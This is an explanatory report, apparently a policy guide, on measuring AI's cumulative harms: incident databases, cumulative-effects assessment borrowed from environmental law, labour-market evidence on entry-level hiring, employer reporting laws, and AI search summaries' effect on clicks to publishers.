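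### Records of incidents, and what they miss

Incident databases have the advantage of recording actual events. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, collected more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses between November 2020 and the autumn of 2025. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 of them and found six ways in which harm came about. Three are intentional: misuse, attacks on AI systems, and systems designed to harm. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and what she calls integration harm, where using AI in a particular setting causes unintended damage.

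Integration harm differs from cumulative harm because Hoffmann's method requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the harm. If a newspaper closes after thirty AI products have each taken 0.8% of its visits, the closure has no such link to any one of them. Her study also leaves out some harms because, she observes, they rarely appear as separate incidents. These include the effects of AI's energy use, of students' overreliance on AI, and of AI companions on human relationships.

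The database also depends on journalists, so it overrepresents attention-grabbing cases. If journalists lose interest in chatbots, the number of recorded cases may fall even as the harm grows.

Li and colleagues call the general problem "trajectory neglect". They mean the underestimation of harms that depend on a history of use, when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. They give three reasons for it:

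- Slow harms are less noticeable. A reviewer can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement may leave no record.
- They are harder to attribute. If someone becomes isolated while using an AI assistant, the assistant may have caused the isolation, or loneliness may have led the person to the assistant.
- They are harder to measure, because someone has to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline before there is anything to count.

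Li and colleagues object to the inference that sustained use must be safe because every answer in a sample was acceptable. A regulator makes the same mistake if it concludes that there is no harm because there have been no incidents. Li and colleagues do not claim that slow harms are worse than sudden ones, and they accept that difficulty in measuring a harm is no evidence that it exists.

Incident reports can't show how much harm there is, but they are still useful for mapping the pathways to harm, since a good one describes how a particular system, employee and customer interacted.

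### How environmental law assesses cumulative effects

Environmental regulators faced this problem long before AI. A US government review reported in 1994 that decisions by more than 400 federal, state and local agencies might affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. Regulators developed a method called cumulative effects assessment, which has been part of good practice in countries such as the United States and Canada for more than 40 years, according to *Cumulative Effects Assessment*, a guide from the International Association for Impact Assessment.

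An assessor begins with a "valued component", something people want to keep, such as a river's salmon. She then sets boundaries in space and time to fit the salmon, covering the whole stretch of river they use and enough past years to show earlier damage. Within these boundaries she adds up the effects of past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever is responsible, along with outside influences such as drought. Finally she judges whether the total is significant, for instance by comparing it with what the component can withstand.

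Suppose the river carries 12 cubic metres of water a second in summer and the salmon need 8. Farms and towns already take 3. A company applies to pump out another 0.4, about 3% of the natural flow, which would leave 8.6. Four similar projects are likely to follow, each taking 0.2. They would reduce the flow to 7.8, too little for the salmon. An assessor who considered only the company's pump, or only the pump and existing uses, would have approved it.

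The valued component can be social as well as natural. *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* (2005), from California's transport department (Caltrans), includes the total effect on a "human community". *Cumulative Impact Assessment and Management* (2013), from the World Bank's International Finance Corporation (IFC), adapts the method into six steps for private companies in emerging markets.

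The method has a mixed record. Federal regulations required it from 1978 under the National Environmental Policy Act, the 1969 law that makes US agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions. For the next two decades, most assessments covered cumulative effects in vague and speculative terms, and some left them out. IAIA notes that the lack of an established procedure was often a central issue in lawsuits. Practice improved after the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversaw the Act, published the handbook *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), although it imposed no new requirements.

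Almost twenty years later, Solomon, Supulski and colleagues, who had taught the method since the early 1990s, still found critical mistakes that left analyses incomplete and disjointed (*Cumulative Effects Analyses for NEPA Documents*, 2016). The Act is also limited to procedure, so an agency that finds a serious cumulative effect must disclose it but may approve the project anyway.

The US requirement then shrank in 2025. In February the Council issued an interim rule rescinding its regulations, and it finalised the rule in January 2026, according to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP). Under the new guidance, agencies analyse "reasonably foreseeable effects", whether or not they are labelled cumulative. The law firm Sive, Paget & Riesel says in *Trump Administration Rescinds CEQ's NEPA Regulations and Issues Guidance to Agencies* that this may reduce how much agencies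 must study climate effects.

According to Mondaq's *Federal Agencies Issue New NEPA Procedures in Response to Executive Order 14154*, most agencies' new procedures do not tell them to consider cumulative effects. The Supreme Court also narrowed the law that year in *Seven County*, holding that the agency reviewing a Utah railway did not have to study separate oil projects the railway might encourage, and that courts should defer to agencies on such choices. Agencies may still consider cumulative effects, but the express duty to do so was easy to remove because it was in regulations, not in the Act.

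For AI, the most useful part of the method is its starting point. Assessors consider what the salmon can withstand before they consider what any one pump does, and they count everyone's pumps. The legal trigger is harder to copy. An environmental assessment begins when someone needs approval for a project, but nobody applies for a permit to put a chatbot on a website, so an AI assessment has no obvious moment to begin and no register of foreseeable projects to add up.

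The boundaries are also harder to draw, because an insurer in Leeds can automate work done in Manila. Workers can also adapt in ways that salmon cannot, by retraining or moving, so any limit on what a job market can withstand will be a rough guess.

IAIA argues that cumulative effects should be central to strategic assessments, which cover a whole plan or programme instead of one project. Strategic assessments suit AI better than project assessments because companies would not have to guess at each other's plans. A public body could, for example, assess all AI use in customer service every year or two.

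### A map for entry-level customer-service jobs

Many employers hire people without experience to answer customer-service calls, chats and emails. The interest to protect is the chance for such people to find a first paid job and learn from it. This differs from protecting the jobs themselves, because a job can disappear for the good reason that nobody needs the work any more. The people with this interest include those who will start looking in two years and will never know that a vacancy would have existed. Customers' interests in getting a quicker answer or reaching a person belong on a separate map.

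The boundaries should include the countries where companies send their calls. They should also include a few years from before modern chatbots, so that earlier trends are visible.

Hoffmann gives the example of OpenAI building a customer-service chatbot that an insurance company offers to its customers. Many insurers would also have a contractor running their call centre. The call-centre staff are not developers, deployers or users of the chatbot, and neither are the people who would have applied for jobs there.

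A participant in the Delphi study objected to holding chatbot makers responsible for call-centre workers. The expert argued that makers of solar cells don't have to look after coal miners, and that the duty lies with the call-centre operators who adopt the chatbots. Many of the other experts would give developers more of the responsibility. A map can leave that dispute open, but it should note that operators know how many people they hired, while developers know how quickly use of their models is growing.

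Different uses of AI have different effects on the demand for customer service staff. A chatbot that resolves complaints unaided reduces the need for staff. Software that suggests answers to human agents lets each agent handle more calls, but it may also make beginners useful sooner and so more attractive to hire. Customers with their own AI assistants may contact companies less often because the assistant can answer their questions, or far more often because complaining has become effortless.

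The next link, a fall in hiring, is easy to overlook because it involves no incident and gives journalists no story. Suppose a call centre employs 100 people and 30 leave each year, so it normally hires 30. AI then lets it manage with 90. The centre dismisses nobody, but it hires 20 people that year instead of 30. A 10% fall in staff has cut openings for beginners by a third.

Hiring the following year depends on whether the staff keeps shrinking. If it stays at 90 and people leave at the same rate, the centre hires 27, and most of the openings have come back. If AI removes another 10% of the jobs, the centre hires only 18. A regulator that tracked only vacancies could mistake a one-year adjustment for a collapse, so it also needs to track the number of staff.

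After that the pathway becomes less certain. Some of the people who were not hired will find other first jobs, and the harm to them may be small. Others will be out of work for longer. Several years later, companies may run short of experienced supervisors because they trained so few beginners.

Many other things affect the same outcome. Companies move calls abroad, improve their websites, lose customers in a recession or face higher wages. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Double counting is also a risk. If the contractor reports losing ten posts, the insurer reports savings from cutting the same ten and the chatbot's developer advertises having automated them, the total is still ten. Anyone who adds the workers' lost pay to the sales that local shops lose because those workers spend less should say that the second loss follows from the first.

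Each link suggests something to measure:

| Link in the pathway | Candidate indicator | What else could change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies use AI to answer customers | Share of contacts that no employee handles | Better websites, simpler products |
| Each customer needs less staff time | Paid staff hours per 1,000 contacts | Harder questions, longer opening hours |
| Employers take on fewer beginners | Hires without experience, alongside total staff | Recession, offshoring, fewer people leaving |
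| Beginners struggle to find work | Months until a first job, for people who would typically apply | The wider job market, changes to benefits |
| Experienced staff become scarce | Time taken to fill supervisor posts | Pay, reorganisation |

The indicators near the top will move first but show little about harm. For example, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) cites figures showing that the share of firms using AI across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. That rise could accompany either more hiring or less. The indicators near the bottom are closer to the interest being protected, but by the time they move it may be too late to help the people affected. A regulator should therefore follow at least one indicator from each end, plus hiring in the middle, where the earliest sign of real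 harm should appear according to the map.

### Ranking harms when the evidence is weak

The usual way to rank risks is to multiply severity by likelihood. The likelihood of slow harms is often unknown, and risks without a likelihood estimate tend to end up at the bottom of the list. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé describe an alternative for such cases, in which policymakers can reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads and preserve the ability to change course, none of which requires a reliable forecast.

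It makes sense to choose which harms to monitor based on their severity and reversibility, and how to monitor them based on the available evidence. The overloaded court's backlog is repairable and easy to count, so a monthly figure is enough. The possible loss of people's ability to check what AI tells them, by contrast, could be serious and hard to reverse, and the evidence for it is thin. That is a reason to start with repeated tests of a sample of the public, because nobody will be able to measure in 2030 how well people could do this in 2026.

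The loss of entry-level customer service jobs is only partly reversible. Employers can reopen vacancies within weeks, but a person who spent two years out of work cannot get that time back. The severity of the harm depends largely on whether other first jobs are available, which the map does not show. Hiring records are cheap to collect and would be needed to test almost any claim about the harm, so it is worth monitoring even for a regulator who doubts that it will be large.

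## Measuring AI's effect on jobs

The map for customer service traced a pathway from companies' use of AI to a shortage of first jobs. To test a pathway like that across a whole economy, researchers need to know which tasks AI could do, whether people use it for those tasks, and how employment, hiring, pay and hours then change. No single source covers all of this.

### From what AI could do to what people use it for

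Exposure is how much of an occupation's work AI can do or assist with. The best-known scores, by Eloundou and colleagues, start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. A task is directly exposed if a language model could cut the time needed to do it by at least half without loss of quality. In the version that many labour studies use, tasks that would need extra software as well as the model to save that much time count half. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four directly exposed and two in need of extra software, scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

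An exposure score of 0.5 doesn't mean that AI will take half the jobs in an occupation, or that anyone in it uses AI. The score also counts a task that AI takes over the same as one that AI helps a person do faster. More exposed occupations tend to involve more education and office work, so comparing them with less exposed ones partly measures those differences, such as those between accountants and cleaners.

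Data on actual use provide some of the missing evidence. For its Economic Index, Anthropic matches conversations with its model Claude to O*NET tasks and has Claude sort them into "automative" uses, which replace a person's work, and "augmentative" ones, which support it. The index covers only Anthropic's customers, so it leaves out an insurer that automates its claims department with another company's model. Anthropic also decides what to publish. Nationally representative surveys of workers, such as the one in Monroe's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), can cover every product, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

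Neither kind of data shows what happened to anyone's job. For that, researchers have several sources with different blind spots:

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official household surveys | Unemployment, including among people looking for a first job | Small groups, such as accountants aged 22 to 25 |
| Payroll records | Monthly headcount and base pay for millions of people | Employers that use another payroll company |
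| Job advertisements | Changes in demand before anyone starts work | Whether the employer filled the post, or meant to |
| Unemployment benefit claims | Recent layoffs, by place and occupation | People whom nobody hired in the first place |
| National employment registers | Pay and hours for nearly every employee | Use of AI, unless researchers add a survey |

Job advertisements have become harder to interpret because AI makes them easier to write, and employers may post more jobs that they have little intention of filling. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), instead uses the state's data on benefit claims to track AI-related job loss. This is a good way to detect layoffs, but it would miss reduced hiring, such as a call centre that dismissed nobody but took on 20 beginners instead of 30.

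National employment figures are too broad to measure AI's effect on jobs. In November 2026, US employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Neither figure has much to do with AI, but people could cite either one to support their view of it.

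### A worked estimate, and three ways to get it wrong

The usual way to estimate an effect without an experiment is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that over three years the number of young workers falls from 100 to 88 in exposed occupations and from 100 to 97 in others. The other occupations serve as the baseline. If exposed occupations would also have lost 3 without AI, the rest of their loss is the effect of AI:

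(88 − 100) − (97 − 100) = −12 + 3 = −9 points

The difficulty is that this condition may not hold. Suppose AI had no effect, but interest rates rose, and software and finance companies, which employ many exposed workers, cut back more than hospitals did. Employment could then fall by 12 among exposed workers and by 3 among the others, and the estimate would still be −9.

Over-hiring can also produce a fall in employment that looks like an effect of AI. Suppose AI-exposed employers had 91 young workers before a boom, hired nine more during it, and later dropped to 88. Other occupations stayed at 100 through the boom and then dropped to 97. An analyst who starts counting at the peak sees a loss of 12 in the exposed group and 3 elsewhere. An analyst who starts before the boom sees a loss of 3 in both groups and concludes that there is no extra loss to explain.

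Offshoring is the third possibility. If companies moved nine of every hundred junior jobs to Manila, domestic payroll records would look the same as if software had replaced those workers.

Analysts can check for each of these by comparing occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates, extending the series back to before the boom, and seeing whether the gap also appears in jobs that are hard to do remotely, since those are hard to send abroad. They can also look at older workers, because a shock to a whole occupation should affect 45-year-olds too. This last check is less conclusive than it sounds, because a company that simply stops hiring loses its young workers first, as they grow older and nobody replaces them.

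Even with a sound baseline, −9 is not the number of jobs lost. If both groups would have ended at 92.5 without AI, and AI caused 4.5 young people to take jobs in other occupations instead of exposed ones, the counts would be 88 and 97. The estimate would be −9, but total employment would not have changed.

The opposite error, underestimating job losses, matters more for a cumulative harm. A method that compares two groups within the economy can't detect damage that AI does equally to both. In the layoff model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, each firm's layoffs reduce sales across the whole sector. If the lost sales eliminate the same number of jobs in both groups, those losses cancel out in the comparison.

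### The Stanford payroll study

The most discussed evidence of harm to young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest. In the data to July 2025, this shortfall was 15%.

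Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the researchers see no sign of job losses across the economy.

The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Fewer people left or lost their jobs than before, and among young workers, departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay has hardly diverged between these occupations, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

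The usage data are the best reason to suspect that AI has reduced young workers' employment. Occupations in which people use Claude mainly to automate work lost young workers, by roughly 10% for each standard deviation (a measure of spread) on the automation scale. The decline shrinks steadily with age. Occupations in which people use Claude more to support their work did not show this decline. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

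Brynjolfsson and colleagues test rival explanations, and some hold up better than others. In a sample going back to 2018, employment of young workers fell by 18% in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates doesn't change that figure, but the adjustment uses a pre-2020 measure that mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect of interest rates on office work. The gap remains when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded. It also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, so offshoring probably doesn't explain all of it.

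Education is a bigger problem. When the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18% falls to 9%, and in the sample that starts in 2021 the adjusted figure is 6% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Two explanations fit the data. Pandemic schooling may have left young graduates less prepared, with the result wrongly attributed to AI. Or AI may be good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

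Over-hiring is also hard to dismiss completely, because the relative decline in exposed occupations began two years before ChatGPT appeared, and whatever started it may not have stopped. But the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, which leaves young workers in exposed jobs about 17 points below their old relative position. A simple return to normal would have stopped in late 2022.

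ADP's clients are larger than the average employer and their staff work in more exposed occupations, so the results may not hold for other employers. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13% in the ADP sample but 2% in the American Community Survey, a large official survey. The survey's margin of error runs from a gap of 5.5% to a small advantage for exposed workers, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference. The gaps are similar in the two sources for professional, information and financial services (23% and 21%) but differ for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, the 19% figure is safer to apply to white-collar work at larger companies than to the whole country.

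In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the results, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause. They now update the main figures every month, which is probably more useful to a regulator than another adjusted estimate.

### Why other studies find less

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard examined whether Danish workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots fared differently from similar ones that did not. They surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support, journalism and software development. Their second survey, in late 2024, reached 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark sent the invitations, so the researchers could link each answer to official records of the person's pay and hours.

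Work changed a good deal. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided chatbots and trained workers to use them, 93% of workers had used one on the job, compared with about 40% where employers did none of these things. Some workers took on new tasks, such as checking AI output. But two years after ChatGPT's launch, adopters' earnings and hours had moved in line with everyone else's, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%.

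Young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but when Humlum and Vestergaard split the figures by employer, they found no larger decline at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This is the best evidence against reading the American pattern as simple replacement, because if chatbots were replacing young workers, employment should fall most at the workplaces that encourage their use.

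This evidence leaves some room for doubt. The records end in December 2024, when most workplace AI was still chatbots that answered questions, and systems that complete a day's work unaided have spread since then. Four in ten workers at the passive workplaces had also used chatbots, which makes the comparison less clear. An employer may also stop hiring before it adopts AI, because it expects AI to improve.

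Comparing workplaces that adopt AI with those that don't can also mislead, because adoption at one workplace can affect jobs at another. If an insurer adopts AI, cuts its prices and wins customers from a rival that has not, the adopter may keep all its staff while the rival sheds some. Adoption then looks harmless or even good for jobs, although it contributed to the rival's job losses. Humlum and Vestergaard's results are therefore strong evidence about how adoption affects people at the adopting workplace, but weaker evidence about how widespread adoption affects the job market.

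Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab track the mix of occupations across the whole labor market, as Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the occupations most at risk should shrink. Their first report, in October 2025, found mostly stability over the 33 months since ChatGPT's launch. An update a year later again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

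That is compatible with the Stanford result. People aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the exposed occupations in 2022. A fall of 11% in that group reduces total employment by at most about 0.6% (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11). A change that small would be hard to see in the national occupational mix, and increased employment of older workers in the same occupations could easily offset it. The Yale series is therefore poorly suited to detecting a loss of entry-level jobs, though it is good for detecting mass displacement.

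Two studies of unemployment from late 2026 seem at first to contradict each other. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young people. It attributes this to people in those occupations taking longer to find new jobs, rather than losing or leaving jobs faster.

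Unemployment can rise without any extra layoffs if unemployed people take longer to find work. If 1.5% of workers leave their jobs each month and 30% of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles at 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 30), or about 4.8%. If only 25% find one, it settles at about 5.7%.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to measure unemployment among new graduates in June, July and August 2026. The rate didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't increase significantly in 2026 either.

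Both studies can be right because one covers graduates as a group and the other covers exposed occupations. A graduate who wanted a marketing job but works in a café does not raise Fairlie and Wu's unemployment rate, but her absence lowers the number of young people in marketing. Fairlie and Wu also looked for a jump in 2026 compared with earlier summers. A gap that had widened a little every year since 2022 would already appear in those earlier summers. Their result still counts against the more dramatic forecasts for the class of 2026.

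Studies also disagree about pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) apply difference-in-differences to 321 occupations, using Anthropic's usage data. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations that use AI heavily, and no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead find a change in employment and hardly any in base pay.

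The Apollo result averages over all ages, which would hide a fall confined to the young. Its wage effect is largest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter, and absent among top earners. This is odd, because AI exposure scores are highest in well-paid office work. Low-paid workers also had unusually large pay rises just after the pandemic, so their pay growth would probably have slowed even without AI. This evidence is not strong enough to show that AI has cut wages.

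Remote work is a recurring alternative explanation for the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Managers who rarely meet their staff may prefer people who need no training, regardless of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that much of the link disappeared once they accounted for working from home. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP's records, the link remained. Fairlie and Wu find some evidence of a connection between remote work and graduate unemployment in 2026.

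Young people in occupations exposed to AI are finding it harder to get hired, at least in the United States. The Stanford and Cleveland studies both show this, using different data, and SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the US and the UK. Nobody has found mass job loss, and it is unsettled how much of the hiring difficulty AI caused. The evidence so far is consistent with any share from close to zero to most of it.

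### What employers say about their own cuts

A simpler approach is to ask employers why they are cutting jobs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US companies announce each month and records the reasons they give. From January to November 2026, companies attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Total announced cuts fell by 41% from the same months of 2025, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

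US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, and most of these job losses are never publicly announced.

The count of job cuts attributed to AI can be too high. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the count is based on employers' stated reasons, not on an independent measure of what drove each cut. A company that is losing customers may blame AI because it prefers to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Another may dismiss people to pay for computing power, so AI is the reason for the cut even though it doesn't do their work.

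Some announced cuts may also never happen. In its guide to economic statistics for traders, CME Group (2026) warns that the report doesn't separate near-term cuts from later ones. In November 2026 the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Treating a plan like that as job losses in November would get the date wrong and overstate how certain the losses are.

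The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. Employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May, more than in August, September, October and November combined (29,680). The drop reflected the timing of announcements by a few large companies, not a collapse in the use of AI in American offices. The monthly count would therefore be a poor trigger for extra state unemployment benefits designed to start automatically once AI job losses passed a set level.

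The count of announced job cuts can also be too low, which is the more serious fault when measuring cumulative harm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the decline to people who were never hired, and companies don't announce the hires they didn't make. Small firms rarely announce anything. If an insurer ends a call-centre contract because of AI, it cuts none of its own staff, and the contractor can truthfully attribute any layoffs to losing a client.

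Employers' stated reasons for job cuts can also miss the effect of other companies' AI. Suppose a newspaper loses a fifth of its visits to AI summaries and dismisses ten reporters. It will probably give falling revenue as the reason, which is true but leaves out the AI summaries. News organisations announced 2,450 job cuts between January and November 2026, slightly more than a year earlier, but we can't tell from their stated reasons how many of those cuts resulted from other companies' AI products.

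These errors don't cancel out in any predictable way. The count is useful as a record of what companies want to say publicly, and as a list of companies to question further. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, pointed out that AI attributions spread from technology firms to insurers and consumer-goods makers in November, which is worth following up with those companies.

### Making employers report

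Several American states now ask employers whether AI was involved in layoffs, mostly through WARN laws, which require larger employers to give advance warning of mass layoffs. New York's labour department added the question to its notice in 2025. Giella reports that no notice cited AI in the following year.

New York's answer of zero is surprising given the national count of 142,393. Perhaps AI caused no mass layoffs in New York, or perhaps employers who mention AI to shareholders are less willing to mention it to the state. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, blames the lack of clear guidance on what counts and whether employers must answer. Analysts can learn very little from the zero because it is consistent with all of these explanations.

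Under Connecticut's law, which took effect in October 2026, employers are also asked whether workforce reductions are connected to AI or other technological change. California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, starts in July 2027 and requires employers to give notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs, relocations or terminations. The state must also publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement and study AI's effect on hiring. The study may be the most useful part, since layoff notices cannot show reduced hiring.

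New York's legislature went further in June 2026 with the AI Labor Information Act. Publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would report every year on workers displaced by AI, hours lost and gained, and jobs created. They would also report positions they chose not to refill because of AI, which layoff notices don't cover. The labour department would publish the results by sector, region and size of business.

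The Senate passed the bill 38 to 22 and the Assembly passed it 105 to 35, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had still not signed it on 27 August, when its sponsors and several unions urged her to, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Giella's December account of state rules mentions only New York's layoff notices.

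State senator George Borrello, who voted against the bill, objected to its fine of $500 a day and asked how anyone would know what to report. He wasn't sure whether using ChatGPT to write an advertisement instead of hiring someone counted. His question is fair because the employer has to say what it would have done without AI, and two identical firms could give different answers in good faith. Economists can't determine that unobserved baseline even with five million payroll records.

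US senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and House members introduced a version in June 2026. Under the bill, both private employers and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs linked to AI. National figures collected on a common form would be better than press announcements, but companies and agencies would still be guessing which layoffs AI caused.

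The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper, relies less on employers' explanations. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that the bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, track how people move between affected jobs, and set benchmarks for which tasks AI may automate. Companies could choose whether to share data on their use of AI, but would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

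Voluntary reporting is cheaper and meets less resistance, but the firms that reply may not be typical. If 100 employers adopt AI, and 50 add ten jobs each while the other 50 cut ten each, the net change is zero. But if 40 of the growing firms report and only 10 of the shrinking ones do, the published total will be a gain of 300 jobs. A larger sample wouldn't correct this if shrinking firms were still less likely to report.

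Compulsory reporting makes employers answer but does not ensure that their answers are accurate. It may even make them less accurate if the answers have consequences. If each job loss attributed to AI led to a tax on automation or a bad headline, employers would give other reasons for the losses, and New York's empty column suggests that some may have done so already.

The better approach is to require facts from employers and leave the causes to analysts. An employer knows how many people it employs in each occupation, how many beginners it hired last year and whether it uses AI to answer customers. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a think tank, suggested adding occupations to the wage records that employers already file and linking businesses' answers about AI to their actual hiring and pay.

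Denmark shows that this can work, since Humlum and Vestergaard didn't have to ask employers whether AI had eliminated any jobs. Linked records would also let researchers study firms that don't use AI but compete with those that do. Researchers would still need information on how AI use is changing. The rules above collect information from employers, but developers hold the detailed records of use. Anthropic publishes its index by choice and could stop. If every large developer had to file a short report showing the share of use by type of task and by whether the model completes the work or assists with it, analysts would have a total that no single company can supply.

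## Measuring AI's effect on news, search and shared knowledge

Governments have counted jobs for decades, but no official series tracks how well a society keeps itself informed. A regulator that wants one should start with what the information ecosystem (the people, institutions and tools through which a society learns things) has to do. It has four functions, and any of them can fail while the others still work:

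- Someone has to produce original reporting and knowledge. A regulator could count working reporters, and new questions on public forums such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other.
- People have to be able to find it. Clicks from search results to websites are one indicator. Whether people can answer a factual question after searching is a better one.
- People have to be able to judge how reliable it is. Two indicators are the share of papers or court filings that cite sources that don't exist, and how well a sample of the public can tell true claims from false ones.
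- Someone has to pay for it. The regulator needs to know publishers' income from readers and advertisers, and the visits that bring in much of that income.

Researchers know far more about clicks than about anything else on this list, mainly because clicks are easy to count.

### Clicks with and without AI summaries

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the links on many of its results pages. The best evidence of their effect on clicks comes from an experiment by Agarwal and Sen, who paid 1,065 American adults to install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For one random group, the extension removed the Overviews and moved the other results up so that the page looked normal. It left Google unchanged for a control group, and sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. The participants did not know the purpose of the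 experiment, according to Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*

Overviews appeared on about 41% of searches. On those searches, they cut clicks to outside websites by about 40%, from 0.62 to 0.37 per search, and raised the share of searches ending without a click from 54% to 73%. When the researchers switched the groups, the effect reversed. Links inside the Overviews supplied only 7% or 8% of the clicks, so a publisher gained little from being cited.

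The 40% loss applies only to searches that show an Overview. If these searches would get clicks about as often as other searches once the Overview was removed, the loss across all searches is about 16% (0.41 × 0.40). A news site that gets half its visits from Google would then lose about 8% of its total visits.

Google disputed an earlier result from the Pew Research Center, which found in 2025 that people clicked an ordinary link on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. Pew's comparison could overstate the effect of summaries, because they may appear mostly on searches that a short answer settles, and people would click less on those anyway. The experiment avoids this problem by removing summaries at random, and it still finds a large drop in clicks when summaries appear. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026),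 which uses a month of browsing data from 900 US adults, found that people clicked a source cited in an AI summary on only about 1% of visits.

Google has also argued that AI search sends publishers fewer but better clicks. In the experiment, people who reached a website stayed just as long and left just as quickly with or without Overviews.

Agarwal and Sen's participants reported no improvement in search quality or in how easily they found information. Radsch, who directs a media centre at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, concludes that users gain nothing measurable from Overviews. But Agarwal and Sen asked participants for their impressions and did not test what they had learned. Someone who gets the same answer with one fewer click saves a little time, even if she doesn't rate the search more highly.

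The sample also consisted of desktop users willing to install an extension. Many of the people the researchers sent to AI Mode dropped out or found ways around it, so the evidence that people clicked even less with AI Mode is weaker than the evidence for the Overviews finding.

This loss is less of a cumulative harm than the earlier example of thirty small products suggested. Google handles about 90% of the world's searches, so it causes most of the effect of AI summaries in search and has the data to see nearly all of it. Standalone chatbots from other companies add losses that Google can't see.

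### Visits to Wikipedia, publishers and forums

Wikipedia is the easiest large site to study because it publishes its traffic data. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions. The German and French articles serve as the baseline because AI Overviews became standard in American search in May 2024 but did not reach the EU until 2025.

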